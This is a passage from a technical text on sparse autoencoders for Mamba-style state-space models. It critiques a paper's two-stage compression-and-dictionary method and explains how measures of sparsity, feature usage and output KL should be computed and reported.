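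SAELens is the standard library for training SAEs. According to the documentation of *recurrentlens*, a smaller library specifically for SSMs, SAELens has some code for Mamba, but an issue about it from October 2024 was still open in May 2026. *recurrentlens* can load Mamba and Mamba-2 models, train SAEs on them, and ablate or amplify single latents. In May 2026 it was in early testing and provided no trained SAEs. Three were planned, for layers 2, 6 and 10 of Mamba-130M, each a TopK SAE with 16,384 latents.

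By default, it records the mixer's output, which the documentation describes as an analogue of the residual stream. This output is only what one layer adds to the stream, so results from it are not directly comparable with those from SAEs trained on the residual stream. The default training run uses 200,000 tokens, about 12 per latent in a dictionary of 16,384. The documentation describes this as a quick check that the software runs, and recommends at least 100 million tokens for research.

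## Compressing activations first and then learning a dictionary

The SAEs described so far have several times as many latents as inputs. In an ICML 2026 paper, Sunku Mohan and colleagues instead compressed each of Mamba-130M's activations into fewer dimensions and then fitted a sparse dictionary to the result. They conclude from this dictionary that Mamba leaves much of its capacity unused, and cite this as one reason for redesigning the model. But their published numbers fit a simpler explanation at least as well, which is that the dictionary represents the original model's activations badly.

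### How the two stages work

The activations come from Mamba-130M reading WikiText-2, a standard collection of Wikipedia text, with 33,000 samples for training and 3,900 for testing. An autoencoder reduces 768 numbers to 460, applies a ReLU and reduces them again to 230. Its decoder has the same layers in reverse and expands the 230 numbers back to 768.

Sunku Mohan and colleagues call this network an SAE but mention no sparsity penalty. Because the ReLU comes before the final reduction, the 230 outputs can be negative and will rarely be exactly zero. Elsewhere they describe the output as "compact summaries of model activations", which is more accurate.

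The sparse codes come from the next stage. Here they apply the 2009 dictionary-learning method to the compressed vectors, with 512 atoms, a sparsity penalty of 1.0 and 500 iterations. The result differs in several ways from the usual wide SAE, such as the one that Wang and colleagues trained on the same size of model:

| | Two-stage procedure | SAE of Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers the dictionary must reconstruct | 230 | 768 |
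| Atoms | 512 | 24,576 |
| Atoms per dimension of the activation | 0.67 | 32 |
| How it finds the code | Iterative search | One pass through an encoder |
| What an atom is | A direction in the compressed space | A direction in the residual stream |

In the two-stage procedure, comparing one compressed vector with every atom takes about 118,000 multiplications, against 19 million for the wide dictionary. This makes it practical to use an iterative search, which avoids the errors that a one-step encoder makes when atoms overlap.

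However, compression can merge features permanently. In the earlier toy network, the direction for computer code was (−0.5, 0.87) and the direction for dates was (−0.5, −0.87). If an autoencoder keeps only the first number, both become −0.5, and no dictionary can then separate them. An autoencoder that minimises squared error keeps whatever accounts for most of the variance, so it can lose rare features, which account for very little of it.

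How much compression removes from Mamba's activations depends on how many dimensions they effectively use. *Attention Layers Add Into Low-Dimensional Residual Subspaces* (2025) reports that about 60% of the directions account for 99% of the variance in the outputs of transformer attention layers, which it describes as surprisingly few. For a width of 768, this would be 461 directions, twice the 230 dimensions that the autoencoder keeps. Mamba may be different, and a nonlinear autoencoder can preserve more than a linear projection onto 230 directions. Sunku Mohan and colleagues also report an "effective dimensionality" of 0.189 for Mamba. If this is a share of the 768 dimensions, it corresponds to about 145, and 230 might be enough. They don't report how much of the variance the autoencoder preserves, which would settle the question.

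The atoms are also harder to interpret than those of an ordinary SAE. One can add an ordinary atom to the residual stream and see what the model does. An atom in the two-stage procedure is a list of 230 numbers that reaches the model's activations only through the decoder, and the decoder also has a ReLU if it mirrors the encoder. Suppose one unit in the decoder computes ReLU(u − 1) and two atoms each add 0.8 to u. Either atom alone leaves the unit at 0, but both together raise it to 0.6. An atom's effect therefore depends on which other atoms are active, so the atom has no fixed direction in the residual stream.

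### Which activations they recorded

Sunku Mohan and colleagues describe the inputs to the autoencoder only as hidden activations with a dimension of 768. Elsewhere they define the vector they analyse as the SSM's hidden state at one time step, which would normally mean the recurrent state. But the recurrent state has 24,576 numbers per layer, and a dimension of 768 fits either the residual stream or the mixer's output. Either way, the dictionary does not describe Mamba's recurrent state directly, and its atoms could represent the current token as easily as information from earlier tokens.

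The paper also does not specify whether each input to the dictionary is a token or a whole passage. For their steering experiments, Sunku Mohan and colleagues add up the hidden states of all tokens in a passage, weighted by an estimate of each token's influence on the others. If the dictionary were fitted to such sums, the number of active atoms would be measured per passage, and the dictionary would probably miss features that occur on a single word. But they report a correlation between the features and the token index, which suggests they used individual tokens, since a whole passage has no token index.

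They also don't name the layer. They cite the same sparsity figure, 98.1%, both to describe layers 0 to 18 and as evidence about layer 20, which they consider a bottleneck. If the figure comes from a single dictionary, at least one of these uses is wrong. If it is an average over all layers, it isn't specific evidence about layer 20.

### What the dictionary statistics show

The paper compares the original, or vanilla, Mamba with two other models. The steered version is the same network with selected activations in layer 20 multiplied by 5 or by 2 while it runs. Stable-Mamba is a redesign with three parallel recurrences and additional gates, trained from scratch. The counts in the table below are calculated from the published percentages and the 512 atoms.

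| Model | Sparsity | Non-zero coefficients per input | Share of atoms active (activation above 0.1) | Number of active atoms | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Mamba | 98.12% | 9.6 | 18.75% | 96 | 9404.5 |
| Steered Mamba | 62.05% | 194 | 60.00% | 307 | 238.2 |
| Stable-Mamba | 58.37% | 213 | 68.95% | 353 | 267.6 |

The paper reports 96 active atoms for vanilla Mamba but only 9.6 non-zero coefficients per input, and it does not explain the difference. The number of active atoms must be a count over many inputs, with about ten of the 96 active on each input. If atoms outside the 96 contribute little, the average active atom fires on about 10% of inputs in vanilla Mamba, compared with about 60% in the other two models. An atom that fires on most inputs is unlikely to represent anything specific.

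Sunku Mohan and colleagues interpret the modified models' lower sparsity as a sign of "denser and more distributed representations" and count it as an improvement. For a dictionary, it is closer to a failure, because Stable-Mamba's code is hardly simpler than the vector it describes. The code uses 213 atoms on average, and any 230 independent atoms can reproduce a vector of 230 numbers exactly.

They also treat the 1.88% "mean usage" of vanilla Mamba's features as further evidence that the model underuses its capacity, but that number is just 100% minus the sparsity of 98.12%. Similarly, they list a fall in sparsity from 98.1% to 85.3% and a rise in usage from 1.88% to 14.7% as two separate gains from Stable-Mamba's new gates, although each figure follows from the other.

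This account also gives Stable-Mamba a sparsity of 85.3%, whereas the dictionary table gives 58.37%. These figures correspond to about 75 and 213 non-zero coefficients per input, respectively. The 85.3% may describe a model with only the new gates, since the paper lists it as the effect of that component, but the paper does not state this. One of its tables also labels Stable-Mamba's column with a different model name, DeepTrace.

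Even if all the figures are correct, the sparsity of a code does not measure how much of its capacity a model uses, because sparsity depends on the penalty and the number of atoms. Adding 512 dictionary atoms that never fire would lower the usage figure from 1.88% to 0.94% without changing Mamba. By the same reasoning, Claude 3 Sonnet would be using less than 0.001% of its capacity, because fewer than 300 of the 34 million latents in its largest dictionary were active on the average token.

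The paper's other measurements also conflict with the idea that the model is underused. Sunku Mohan and colleagues found that the raw activations had a sparsity of only 0.015 and described them as dense. Nearly all of the model's own activations are therefore in use, and the zeros come from the dictionary.

They also report, as a sign of underuse, that the top 20 features carry only 8.3% of the task-relevant signal, an average of 0.415% each. If no other feature carries more than that, it takes at least 241 features to carry the whole signal, so it must be spread quite widely. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the 96 active atoms, because if those carried all of the signal, the top 20 would carry at least 21% of it.

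Vanilla Mamba's reconstruction error is 9404.5, which is 39 times the steered model's, and its code uses a twentieth as many atoms. Fewer atoms usually mean a larger error, so these figures do not show that vanilla Mamba has simpler or emptier activations. A poor fit would explain them better. The paper gives no unit for the error and no variance for the inputs, so readers cannot calculate what share of the activations the dictionary explains.

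Training may also have been too short. The basic version of the 2009 method uses one vector per iteration, so 500 iterations would train the dictionary on fewer vectors than it has atoms. Larger batches would help, but the paper does not give a batch size.

### How scale changes sparsity

The steered model differs from vanilla Mamba only in that some of its activations are larger. As with an SAE trained on unnormalised activations, this alone can make a code less sparse, and for dictionary learning one can work out the exact size of the effect. The usual form of the method chooses the code a that minimises

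½‖x − D a‖² + α‖a‖₁,

where D is the dictionary and α is the penalty, here 1.0. The factor of ½ was absent from the earlier formula, so α = 1 corresponds to λ = 2 there.

Now multiply the activation x by a constant c, and write the new code as a = c b. The quantity to minimise becomes

½‖c x − c D b‖² + α‖c b‖₁ = c² [ ½‖x − D b‖² + (α/c)‖b‖₁ ].

The factor c² does not affect which b is best, and the expression in brackets is the original problem with a penalty of α/c instead of α. Since b and c b have the same zeros, multiplying every activation by 5 has the same effect on sparsity as dividing the penalty by 5.

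The effect is easy to calculate if the atoms are orthonormal (perpendicular and of length 1). Each coefficient is then the activation's projection on the atom, moved towards zero by α, or zero if the projection is smaller than α in magnitude. If the penalty α is 1, a projection of 0.6 gives a coefficient of 0. Amplifying the activation fivefold raises the projection to 3 and the coefficient to 2. The table shows the same calculation for an activation with four projections.

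| | Original, penalty 1 | Five times as large, penalty 1 | Original, penalty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projections | 2.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 12, 3, 1.5, 0.5 | 2.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Code | 1.4, 0, 0, 0 | 11, 2, 0.5, 0 | 2.2, 0.4, 0.1, 0 |
| Sparsity | 75% | 25% | 25% |
| Squared error | 1.46 | 3.25 | 0.13 |
| Error as a share of squared length | 23% | 2.1% | 2.1% |

Amplification lowers the sparsity from 75% to 25%, although the activation contains the same information as before.

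In the steered model, Sunku Mohan and colleagues multiplied 435 of the 768 numbers by 5 and 155 by 2, and left 178 unchanged. If all the numbers were equally large to begin with, this would make the vector about 3.9 times as long, which would have roughly the same effect on sparsity as lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.26. The comparison is rough because unequal factors also change the vector's direction, and it applies only if the team recorded the activations at the steered site or soon after it.

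Rescaling each model's activations to the same average length before fitting the dictionary would have removed most of this effect. The paper does not mention this step.

The autoencoder adds another problem of scale, which also affects Stable-Mamba. Doubling the weights and biases of the encoder's last layer and halving the decoder's first-layer weights doubles every compressed vector but leaves the reconstruction unchanged. Two equally good autoencoders can therefore produce compressed vectors on different scales, and a penalty of 1.0 will then have a stronger effect on one than on the other. If Sunku Mohan and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each model, part of the difference in sparsity could come from these arbitrary differences in scale. If they used vanilla Mamba's autoencoder for all three, they applied it to activations from two models it was not trained on.

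Something besides scale must have changed in the published results, most likely the quality of the fit. For any fixed dictionary, amplifying an activation never lowers the squared error of its best code. In the worked example, amplification raises the squared error from 1.46 to 3.25, but in the published results the error falls by a factor of 39. Smaller activations could explain a lower error, but they would also make the code sparser.

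A rough calculation supports this. With orthonormal atoms and a penalty of 1, the unexplained part of each projection is at most 1, so a dictionary that covers all 230 dimensions would leave a squared error of at most 230 per vector. If the published errors are squared errors per compressed vector, those for steered Mamba (238) and Stable-Mamba (268) are close to this limit, while the error for vanilla Mamba is 41 times the limit. Learned atoms overlap, so the limit is not exact for them, but an excess this large would suggest that the dictionary misses some directions in which the compressed vectors are large. This would also fit the small number of active atoms, because 96 atoms can cover at most 96 of the 230 dimensions.

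### Correlations with strength, position and sparsity

Sunku Mohan and colleagues also report that the autoencoder's features correlate with activation strength (0.87), the token's position in the text (0.65) and sparsity (0.45). They conclude that the model "explicitly tracks activation strength" and choose strength as the main quantity to steer.

Almost any autoencoder should produce a high correlation with strength. If a ReLU network has no bias terms, doubling its input doubles all of its outputs, even when its weights are random. Features computed from an activation therefore tend to be large when the activation is large. The paper does not compare the 0.87 correlation with the value for an untrained autoencoder, which would be necessary to show that Mamba itself tracks strength.

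The correlation with position could have a similar cause. If the norm of the activations grows or shrinks through a passage, any feature that tracks the norm will also track position. One could test this by comparing only activations of equal norm.

The paper locates the positional information in "subspaces" 128, 256, 384, 512 and 640. There are only 230 autoencoder latents and 512 atoms, so 640 must be one of the 768 dimensions of the original activation, which the paper elsewhere indexes from 0 to 767. At least part of this result is therefore about the model's raw activations, not learned features. The regular spacing may only reflect which dimensions the researchers examined, since there is no obvious reason why training would place positional information at every 128th dimension.

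The correlation of 0.45 with sparsity is the hardest to interpret. Sunku Mohan and colleagues take it to mean that Mamba encodes information nonlinearly and spreads it across dimensions, but a single correlation cannot show either. It is also unclear whether they mean the sparsity of the raw activations, the compressed vectors or the dictionary's codes.

Later in the paper, Sunku Mohan and colleagues give 0.87 again, this time as the "strength" of circuits derived from the autoencoder, and say that these circuits align most strongly with the task. A correlation with the size of an activation is not evidence of usefulness for a task. If this second 0.87 is a separate measurement, the paper does not describe how they made it.

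### A fairer comparison

A repeat of the study should record activations from all three models on the same tokens, at the same layer and at a stated site. It should then normalise each model's activations as Templeton and colleagues did, so that the penalty is comparable across models.

The simplest way to remove the arbitrary scale of the compressed vectors is to leave out the autoencoder and fit the dictionary to the 768 numbers directly. If compression is necessary to save compute, the researchers should rescale the compressed vectors as well, decode the dictionary's output and measure the error in the original activations. They should also report the autoencoder's error on its own, so readers can see which stage loses the information.

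They should then vary the penalty and compare the models' explained variance at equal L0, or their L0 at equal explained variance. If vanilla Mamba needs ten atoms to explain 90% of the variance and Stable-Mamba needs 200, the models do represent text differently. The published table cannot show this because L0 and explained variance both differ between the models.

*SNIP Scope*, a small project that trained an SAE on a tiny transformer, is a useful example of what to report. It gives the reconstruction error and explained variance on 40,000 held-out activations, along with the number of active latents and the share of dead ones. Its SAE expands 96-dimensional activations to 384 latents, of which at most 16 can fire for each input. As a control, it reconstructs the same activations from their first 16 principal components. For vanilla Mamba, the equivalent control would use ten components.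 If ten fixed components explain as much variance as ten atoms chosen separately for each input, the dictionary has added little.

An experiment that needs little compute would test the effect of steering directly. The researchers could take their recordings from vanilla Mamba, multiply the same 435 numbers by 5 and the same 155 by 2, and fit the dictionary again. The change would exist only in the stored data, so no later layer would respond to it. If sparsity still fell from 98% to about 62%, the published difference would be due to the multiplication and not to any change in how the model processes text.

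Stable-Mamba needs a different control because it differs from vanilla Mamba in training as well as design. The control should be a vanilla Mamba trained from scratch on the same data for the same number of steps. Comparing untrained copies of both designs would also show how much of the difference in sparsity exists before training.

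## Measuring how sparse the features are and how evenly they are used

Sparsity describes how many latents fire on one token, while usage describes how activity is spread over the dictionary across a whole corpus. An SAE can be sparse without using its dictionary evenly, for example by activating the same two latents on every token. The usual measures of both are easy to calculate, but several depend on details that papers often leave out, such as dictionary size or sample length.

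Suppose an SAE with eight latents, A to H, reads four tokens and produces these coefficients:

| | A | B | C | D | E to H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Firing rate | 100% | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Share of total activity | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |

The next table gives the value of each measure for this code, where n is the number of latents and p_i is latent i's share of the total activity. The last column gives the values after deleting the four latents that never fire. Deleting them leaves every reconstruction the same, so any measure that changes depends partly on the size of the dictionary.

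| Measure | Calculation | All 8 latents | 4 live latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Average number of non-zero coefficients per token | 2 | 2 |
| Share of zeros (sparsity) | 1 − L0/n | 75% | 50% |
| Mean firing rate | L0/n | 25% | 50% |
| Dead share | Latents that never fire, divided by n | 50% | 0% |
| Gini index | Formula below | 0.66 | 0.31 |
| Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation of the shares divided by their mean | 1.32 | 0.61 |
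| Usage entropy H | −Σ p_i log₂ p_i | 1.75 bits | 1.75 bits |
| Effective number of latents | 2^H | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| KL from uniform use | log₂ n − H | 1.25 bits | 0.25 bits |

### How many latents fire

L0 is the most direct measure of sparsity. Once n is known, the share of zeros and the mean firing rate add no information, because the firing rates of all latents sum to L0 (here 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 2). *The Deepfake Detective* (2025), which trains SAEs on a model that detects faked images, reports both the share of zeros per sample and the mean firing rate. On the same data, the average share of zeros and the mean firing rate must add up to 1. The paper also treats the number of active latents as a layer's effective dimensionality, but that number also depends on the SAE's penalty and dictionary size.

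L0 can also vary widely around its average. An SAE on a recurrent state might use 4 latents near the start of a document, when the state holds little information, and 60 near the end. An average of 32 would describe neither case, so L0 for recurrent states is worth plotting against position in the document.

Counting non-zero coefficients (L0) can require a threshold because, as Shu and colleagues point out, a ReLU can leave small positive values. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, object that L0 treats a tiny coefficient the same as a large one, which makes it unsuitable for noisy data. A threshold helps, but the count then depends on the threshold chosen. For the code (2, 0.15, 0.05, 0.01), L0 is 4 with no threshold and 2 with a threshold of 0.1.

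A fixed threshold also makes the count depend on scale. Multiplying the same code by five raises the number of coefficients above 0.1 from two to three. Sunku Mohan and colleagues use this threshold to count active atoms, so amplification alone could raise the count for their steered model, even if the same coefficients remained zero.

The distribution of firing rates contains more information than their mean. An SAE with 16,384 latents and an L0 of 64 has a mean firing rate of 0.39%. If 32 of its latents fire on every token, they account for half of L0, and the remaining latents fire on only 0.2% of tokens on average. A histogram of firing rates with a logarithmic axis shows the two groups clearly.

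The lower end of the histogram depends on the sample size, so the share of dead latents means little unless the number of tokens is also reported. A latent with firing rate r has a probability of about e^(−rT) of not firing on any of T independent tokens. If it fires on one token in a million, it has an 82% chance of not firing in a sample of 200,000 tokens, but it will almost certainly fire in a sample of 10 million.

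Measuring how often latents fire takes a larger sample for recurrent states, because a latent may fire for many tokens in a row. If a latent fires on one token in a million on average, but in runs of 100 tokens, a run begins only once per 100 million tokens, and a sample of 10 million tokens will miss it about 90% of the time. The number of separate documents in the sample therefore matters as much as the number of tokens.

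### How evenly the corpus uses the dictionary

The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of income, is 0 when all latents have equal shares and approaches 1 when a single latent has everything. Hurley and Rickard give the formula

G = 1 − 2 Σ p_(k) (n − k + ½)/n,

where p_(1) is the smallest share and p_(n) the largest. In the example, the four zeros contribute nothing. The other shares, from smallest to largest, have weights of 3.5/8, 2.5/8, 1.5/8 and 0.5/8, so the sum is 0.172 and G = 1 − 0.344 = 0.656.

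Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, and only the Gini index met all six. Measured sparsity should fall when activity moves from a large coefficient to a small one, or when the same amount is added to every coefficient. It should stay the same when every coefficient is multiplied by a constant, or when the whole list is duplicated. It should rise when one coefficient keeps growing, or when zeros are added.

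The coefficient of variation and the KL divergence from uniform use also meet these criteria, although neither was among the fifteen in this form. All three measure inequality, and they usually rise and fall together. The coefficient of variation gives more weight to the largest shares, and its maximum, √(n − 1), grows with n. Economists call the KL divergence from uniform use the Theil index.

The criterion about adding zeros makes sense for a fixed set of coefficients, but it causes trouble when dictionaries differ in size. If the Gini index among the live latents is G_live, then the index for the whole dictionary is

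G = 1 − (live latents / n) × (1 − G_live).

Young's dictionary had 316 live atoms out of 2,048 at his main recording site, so its Gini index must be at least 0.85 even if all the live atoms are used equally. The financial SAEs of Roy and colleagues had at most 69 live latents out of 32,768, so their index must be at least 0.997. In dictionaries like these, the index mostly measures what fraction of the features are dead.

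Usage entropy does not have this problem, because a latent with a share of zero contributes nothing. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy in bits gives the effective number of latents. In the example this is 2^1.75 ≈ 3.4, so usage is as evenly spread as it would be over 3.4 equally active latents. The base has to match the entropy's units. Using e instead of 2 would give 5.75, which is impossible with only four live latents.

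Two papers can still report different entropies for the same code, because a latent's share of usage can be based on how often it fires or on how strongly. If latent D fired with a strength of 20 on token 4 instead of 2, its firing rate would remain 25%, but its share of the activity would rise from 12.5% to 59%. Hurley and Rickard's Shannon measure squares the values before normalising them, which would lower the usage entropy in the original example from 1.75 to 1.19 bits.

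Small samples bias usage entropy downwards. If 16,384 latents are equally active, the true entropy is 14 bits. But 100 tokens with an L0 of 64 contain only 6,400 firings, so entropy computed from each latent's share of firings cannot exceed about 12.6 bits.

The KL divergence from the usage distribution to the uniform distribution, with usage as the first argument, is the maximum possible entropy minus the usage entropy, so for a given n it adds no information beyond the entropy. In the example it is 1.25 bits. If the uniform distribution comes first instead, the divergence is infinite whenever a latent is dead. Both versions describe only the dictionary, not how a latent affects the model's predictions.

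### The same L0 with different usage

Suppose a second SAE also activates two latents per token with equal strength, but uses A and B on token 1, C and D on token 2, E and F on token 3, and G and H on token 4. Its L0 and sparsity are the same as before, but its usage entropy is 3 bits, the maximum for eight latents. A third SAE that activates all eight latents equally on every token also has a usage entropy of 3 bits.

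| | Original code | Different pair for each token | All latents on every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Usage entropy | 1.75 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| Average entropy across latents on one token | 1 bit | 1 bit | 3 bits |
| Difference between the two entropies | 0.75 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

High usage entropy therefore doesn't show on its own that a code is good, since a code can reach the maximum by giving each token its own latents or by activating every latent on every token. The difference in the last row separates these two cases because it measures how strongly the choice of latents depends on the token. On real data, the average should weight each token by its total activity. A large difference does not prove that the latents are meaningful, since an SAE that assigned latents to tokens arbitrarily would also have one.

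Papers use the word entropy for at least three properties of a code:

- **Across latents on one token.** This entropy is low when a few latents dominate the reconstruction of that token. In the original code it is 1 bit for every token.
- **Across tokens for one latent.** This entropy is low when a latent is active in only a few places. It is 2 bits for A, 1 bit for B and 0 for C and D.
- **Across latents over a corpus.** This is usage entropy, which is low when a few latents do most of the work.

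A selective latent should have low entropy across tokens, while a dictionary whose latents are used evenly should have high usage entropy, so a drop in entropy can be good or bad depending on which one was measured. Sunku Mohan and colleagues plot a third kind of entropy for each layer, which describes how attribution is distributed among parameters and doesn't involve latents.

### An older penalty based on KL divergence

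Researchers once used a KL divergence to make autoencoders sparse. Ng (2011), in *Sparse autoencoder*, describes the method for hidden units whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. One chooses a small target ρ, such as 0.05, and calculates each unit's mean activation ρ̂_j over the training set. The penalty for unit j is

KL(ρ‖ρ̂_j) = ρ ln(ρ/ρ̂_j) + (1 − ρ) ln((1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ̂_j)).

The loss includes the sum of these penalties over all units, multiplied by a constant. If the target is 0.05 and a unit's actual mean is 0.2, the penalty is 0.05 ln(0.25) + 0.95 ln(1.1875) = 0.094 nats. The penalty is zero when the mean equals the target and grows as the mean moves away in either direction. Ng trained 100 such units on 10 × 10 pixel image patches, and they learned to detect edges at different positions and angles.

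The penalty controls each unit's average over the training set and not the number of units active on a token. With 100 units and a target of 0.05, it is zero in all of these cases:

- Each input switches five units fully on, and every unit takes its turn equally often.
- All 100 units are fully on for 5% of inputs and off for the rest.
- Every unit has an activation of 0.05 on every input.

Only the first case resembles the sparse code of a modern SAE. In the last case, L0 is 100. TopK has the opposite limitation, because it fixes the number of latents per token but allows the same k latents to fire on every token.

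Using the same target for every unit also discourages rare features. A unit with a mean activation of 0.001 incurs a penalty of 0.148 nats, more than a unit whose mean activation is four times the target. Language contains many concepts that occur less than once per thousand tokens, and a unit dedicated to one of them would have to fire on other things to approach the target. The formula also doesn't work with ReLU latents unless they are rescaled, because their means can exceed 1.

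### Several meanings of sparsity in one paper

Sunku Mohan and colleagues define sparsity in their methods as the fraction of near-zero activations, but the paper uses the word and its relatives for several other quantities:

| What the paper describes as sparse | Published figure | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 0.015 | Probably the share of values near zero |
| Layers, by Gini index | 60% in early layers, falling to 15% | Inequality of variance among dimensions |
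| Dictionary codes | 98.12% | Share of coefficients that are zero |
| Features that emerge in training | 77 of 768 | Share of dimensions that specialise |

The raw figure of 0.015, which they interpret as dense, would mean that only about 12 of the 768 numbers are near zero. They calculate the Gini index from the variance of each dimension, so a dimension with a constant value of 5 counts as inactive even though it is never near zero. A layer can therefore have both dense activations and a high Gini index.

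The Gini index also depends on the coordinates. Suppose two independent features lie along the two axes of a plane, with variances of 9 and 1. The Gini index of the variances is 0.4. Rotating the plane by 45 degrees gives each axis a variance of 5, and the index falls to 0, although the information in the plane is unchanged. A model that spreads its features over many dimensions, as superposition implies, will tend to have a low index however few features are active.

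Sunku Mohan and colleagues interpret the fall from 60% to 15% as early filtering followed by gradual integration of information. But they also found fewer dead dimensions in deeper layers. Dead dimensions raise the Gini index by themselves, so the two trends may reflect the same result.

The paper's comparison with a transformer is weak evidence that the architectures differ. The transformer's figure falls from 55% to 15%, so the models differ by 5 percentage points at the start and not at all at the end. The paper also applies "sparsity thresholds" of 1.2 to Mamba and 1.5 to the transformer. A Gini index needs no threshold and never exceeds 1, so the thresholds must apply to some other quantity, perhaps the variance. If the percentages count the dimensions below a threshold, they are not Gini indices, and they depend on the scale of the activations, which the paper reports is much smaller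 in Mamba than in the transformer.

The paper attributes most of the task-relevant signal to the 77 emerging features. This is also difficult to reconcile with the result that the top 20 features carry only 8.3% of it, because any 77 features could then carry at most about 32%. The two statements conflict unless they refer to different signals or different sets of features.

The paper lists sparsity, entropy, the coefficient of variation and KL divergence as measures of how the dictionary is used, but its table of dictionary statistics contains only sparsity and the share of active atoms. The coefficient of variation appears in the analysis of parameters, but the paper interprets it inconsistently. One caption associates a higher value with stability, while the appendix cites an extremely low value as a sign of high stability.

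### Whether sparsity or firing rate predicts interpretability

L0 alone cannot show that a code is interpretable, because a TopK SAE reaches whatever L0 the researcher sets on almost any data, including the activations of a network with random weights. Many researchers do assume that a sparser code is easier to interpret. Shu and colleagues, for example, write that weakening the sparsity penalty may reduce interpretability.

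MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, trained TopK SAEs on GraphCast, a weather model, and on a randomly initialised copy as a control. Latents with daily and seasonal cycles appeared in both, because the weather data has these cycles. The trained model's latents seemed much more closely related to atmospheric phenomena, while those of the random copy mostly responded to particular regions of the globe. L0 does not measure this difference, though the evidence for it was only a visual comparison of the 20 most active latents in each model.

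MacMillan and Ouellette also note that sparsity and reconstruction error are useful for comparing SAEs but do not directly measure interpretability, so they tested latents against labelled maps of tropical cyclones. The best latent in an SAE with 4,096 latents identified cyclones with an F1 score of 0.48, compared with 0.01 for the best single neuron. About one location in 10,000 had a cyclone, while the average latent in this SAE fired 0.8% of the time (32/4,096). A latent that matched cyclones perfectly would therefore fire about 80 times less often than average, so a rule that discards rarely firing latents could remove it.

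At the other extreme, researchers often suspect that very frequent latents are artefacts of training. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, looking at latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. They found the directions spanned by the frequent latents of an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, a transformer. They then removed these directions from the activations and trained a new SAE on what remained.

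The new SAE learned almost no frequent latents. When the directions of an equal number of less frequent latents were removed instead, the frequent ones returned. The result was the same with 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and longer training did not reduce the number of frequent latents. This is good evidence that the frequent latents reflect something in the model's activations, though it does not show that each one has a clear meaning.

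Most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Because a latent's activation cannot be negative, an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can take either sign. Usage measures count the pair as two latents, although together they describe a single line in the activation space.

Sun and colleagues could explain some of these latents. One group tracks the distance from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. Another promotes or suppresses tokens with a particular first letter. One latent in this second group fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Another latent fires on only 0.6% of tokens, and 95 of the 100 it affects most begin with S. The two are about equally clear, although the first fires about 27 times as often. These are selected examples, not a random sample.

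Other frequent latents have no fixed meaning. Some fire throughout long passages and seem to represent whatever the current topic is. Sun and colleagues amplified pairs of these latents and asked a language model to judge which latent's examples the resulting text resembled. The judge was undecided in 2% to 5% of cases for the most responsive pairs when the examples came from the same document, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other documents. The usual way to interpret a latent, reading its strongest examples from across a corpus, would probably fail for these latents. Similar latents could be common in a recurrent state, which also carries information about the preceding passage, but Sun and colleagues studied only transformers.

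Another group of latents has little direct influence on which token comes next but affects how certain the model is. Disabling one pair noticeably lowered the entropy of the model's predictions. These latents were hard to interpret from the text they fired on.

A low firing rate can be misleading too. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) considers features that vary continuously, such as a position on a circle. A larger SAE can reduce its loss slightly by dividing the circle into more arcs, each with its own latent. Suppose such a feature is present on 10% of tokens and two neighbouring latents are active at a time. Each latent then fires on an average of 5% of tokens if there are four latents, and about 0.8% if there are 24. The larger SAE has rarer latents and higher usage entropy, but it has learned no additional feature. The paper warns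 that dividing the circle this way may leave fewer latents for rarer features.

On this evidence, neither L0 nor firing rate can reliably replace testing what a latent represents. A latent that fires on more than 10% of tokens is worth checking, including for correlation with position and effect on the output, but its firing rate alone is not a reason to discard it. Comparisons between models need special care with frequent latents, because their activations often overlap by chance.

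### A minimum set of numbers to report

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends monitoring the fraction of active latents and the reconstruction of held-out activations, because a low training loss does not imply interpretability. For SAEs on state-space models, a useful minimum would be:

| Number | Details to give with it |
|---|---|
| Dictionary size | Recording site and layer |
| L0 | Threshold, spread across tokens, and change with position in the document |
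| Explained variance | Measured on documents not used in training |
| Dead share | Number of tokens and documents in the sample |
| Firing rates | Histogram, and the number of latents above 10% |
| Usage entropy in bits | Whether shares count firings or strength, and the effective number of latents |
| Average entropy across latents on one token | Same tokens and same definition of shares as for usage entropy |
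| All of the above for an untrained copy of the model | Same SAE settings and same text |

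## Testing features by the KL divergence of the model's output

None of these numbers shows whether the model uses the features an SAE has found. Testing this requires changing the activations while the model runs and measuring how its predictions change.

Squared error is a poor substitute for this test because it weights errors in all directions equally, while later layers may depend on some directions but not others. Suppose the activation is (3, 3) and later layers use only the first number. The reconstruction (3, 1) has a squared error of 4 but doesn't change the model's predictions. The reconstruction (2, 3) has a squared error of only 1 but reduces the number those layers use by a third.

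*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) includes end-to-end SAEs, which are trained to preserve the model's output and generally have a large reconstruction error but a low output KL. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss to compare their SAEs, but they call it only a proxy for their goal of finding interpretable features that explain the model's behaviour.

### Running the model on the reconstruction

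The most direct test replaces one layer's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and lets the rest of the model run as usual. *SharedSAE* (2026), which trains one dictionary for several language models, measures two things. Output KL is the divergence between the next-token distributions before and after the replacement, averaged over positions. The share of loss recovered compares the reconstruction with a crude substitute, the mean activation:

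loss recovered = (L_mean − L_SAE) / (L_mean − L_original)

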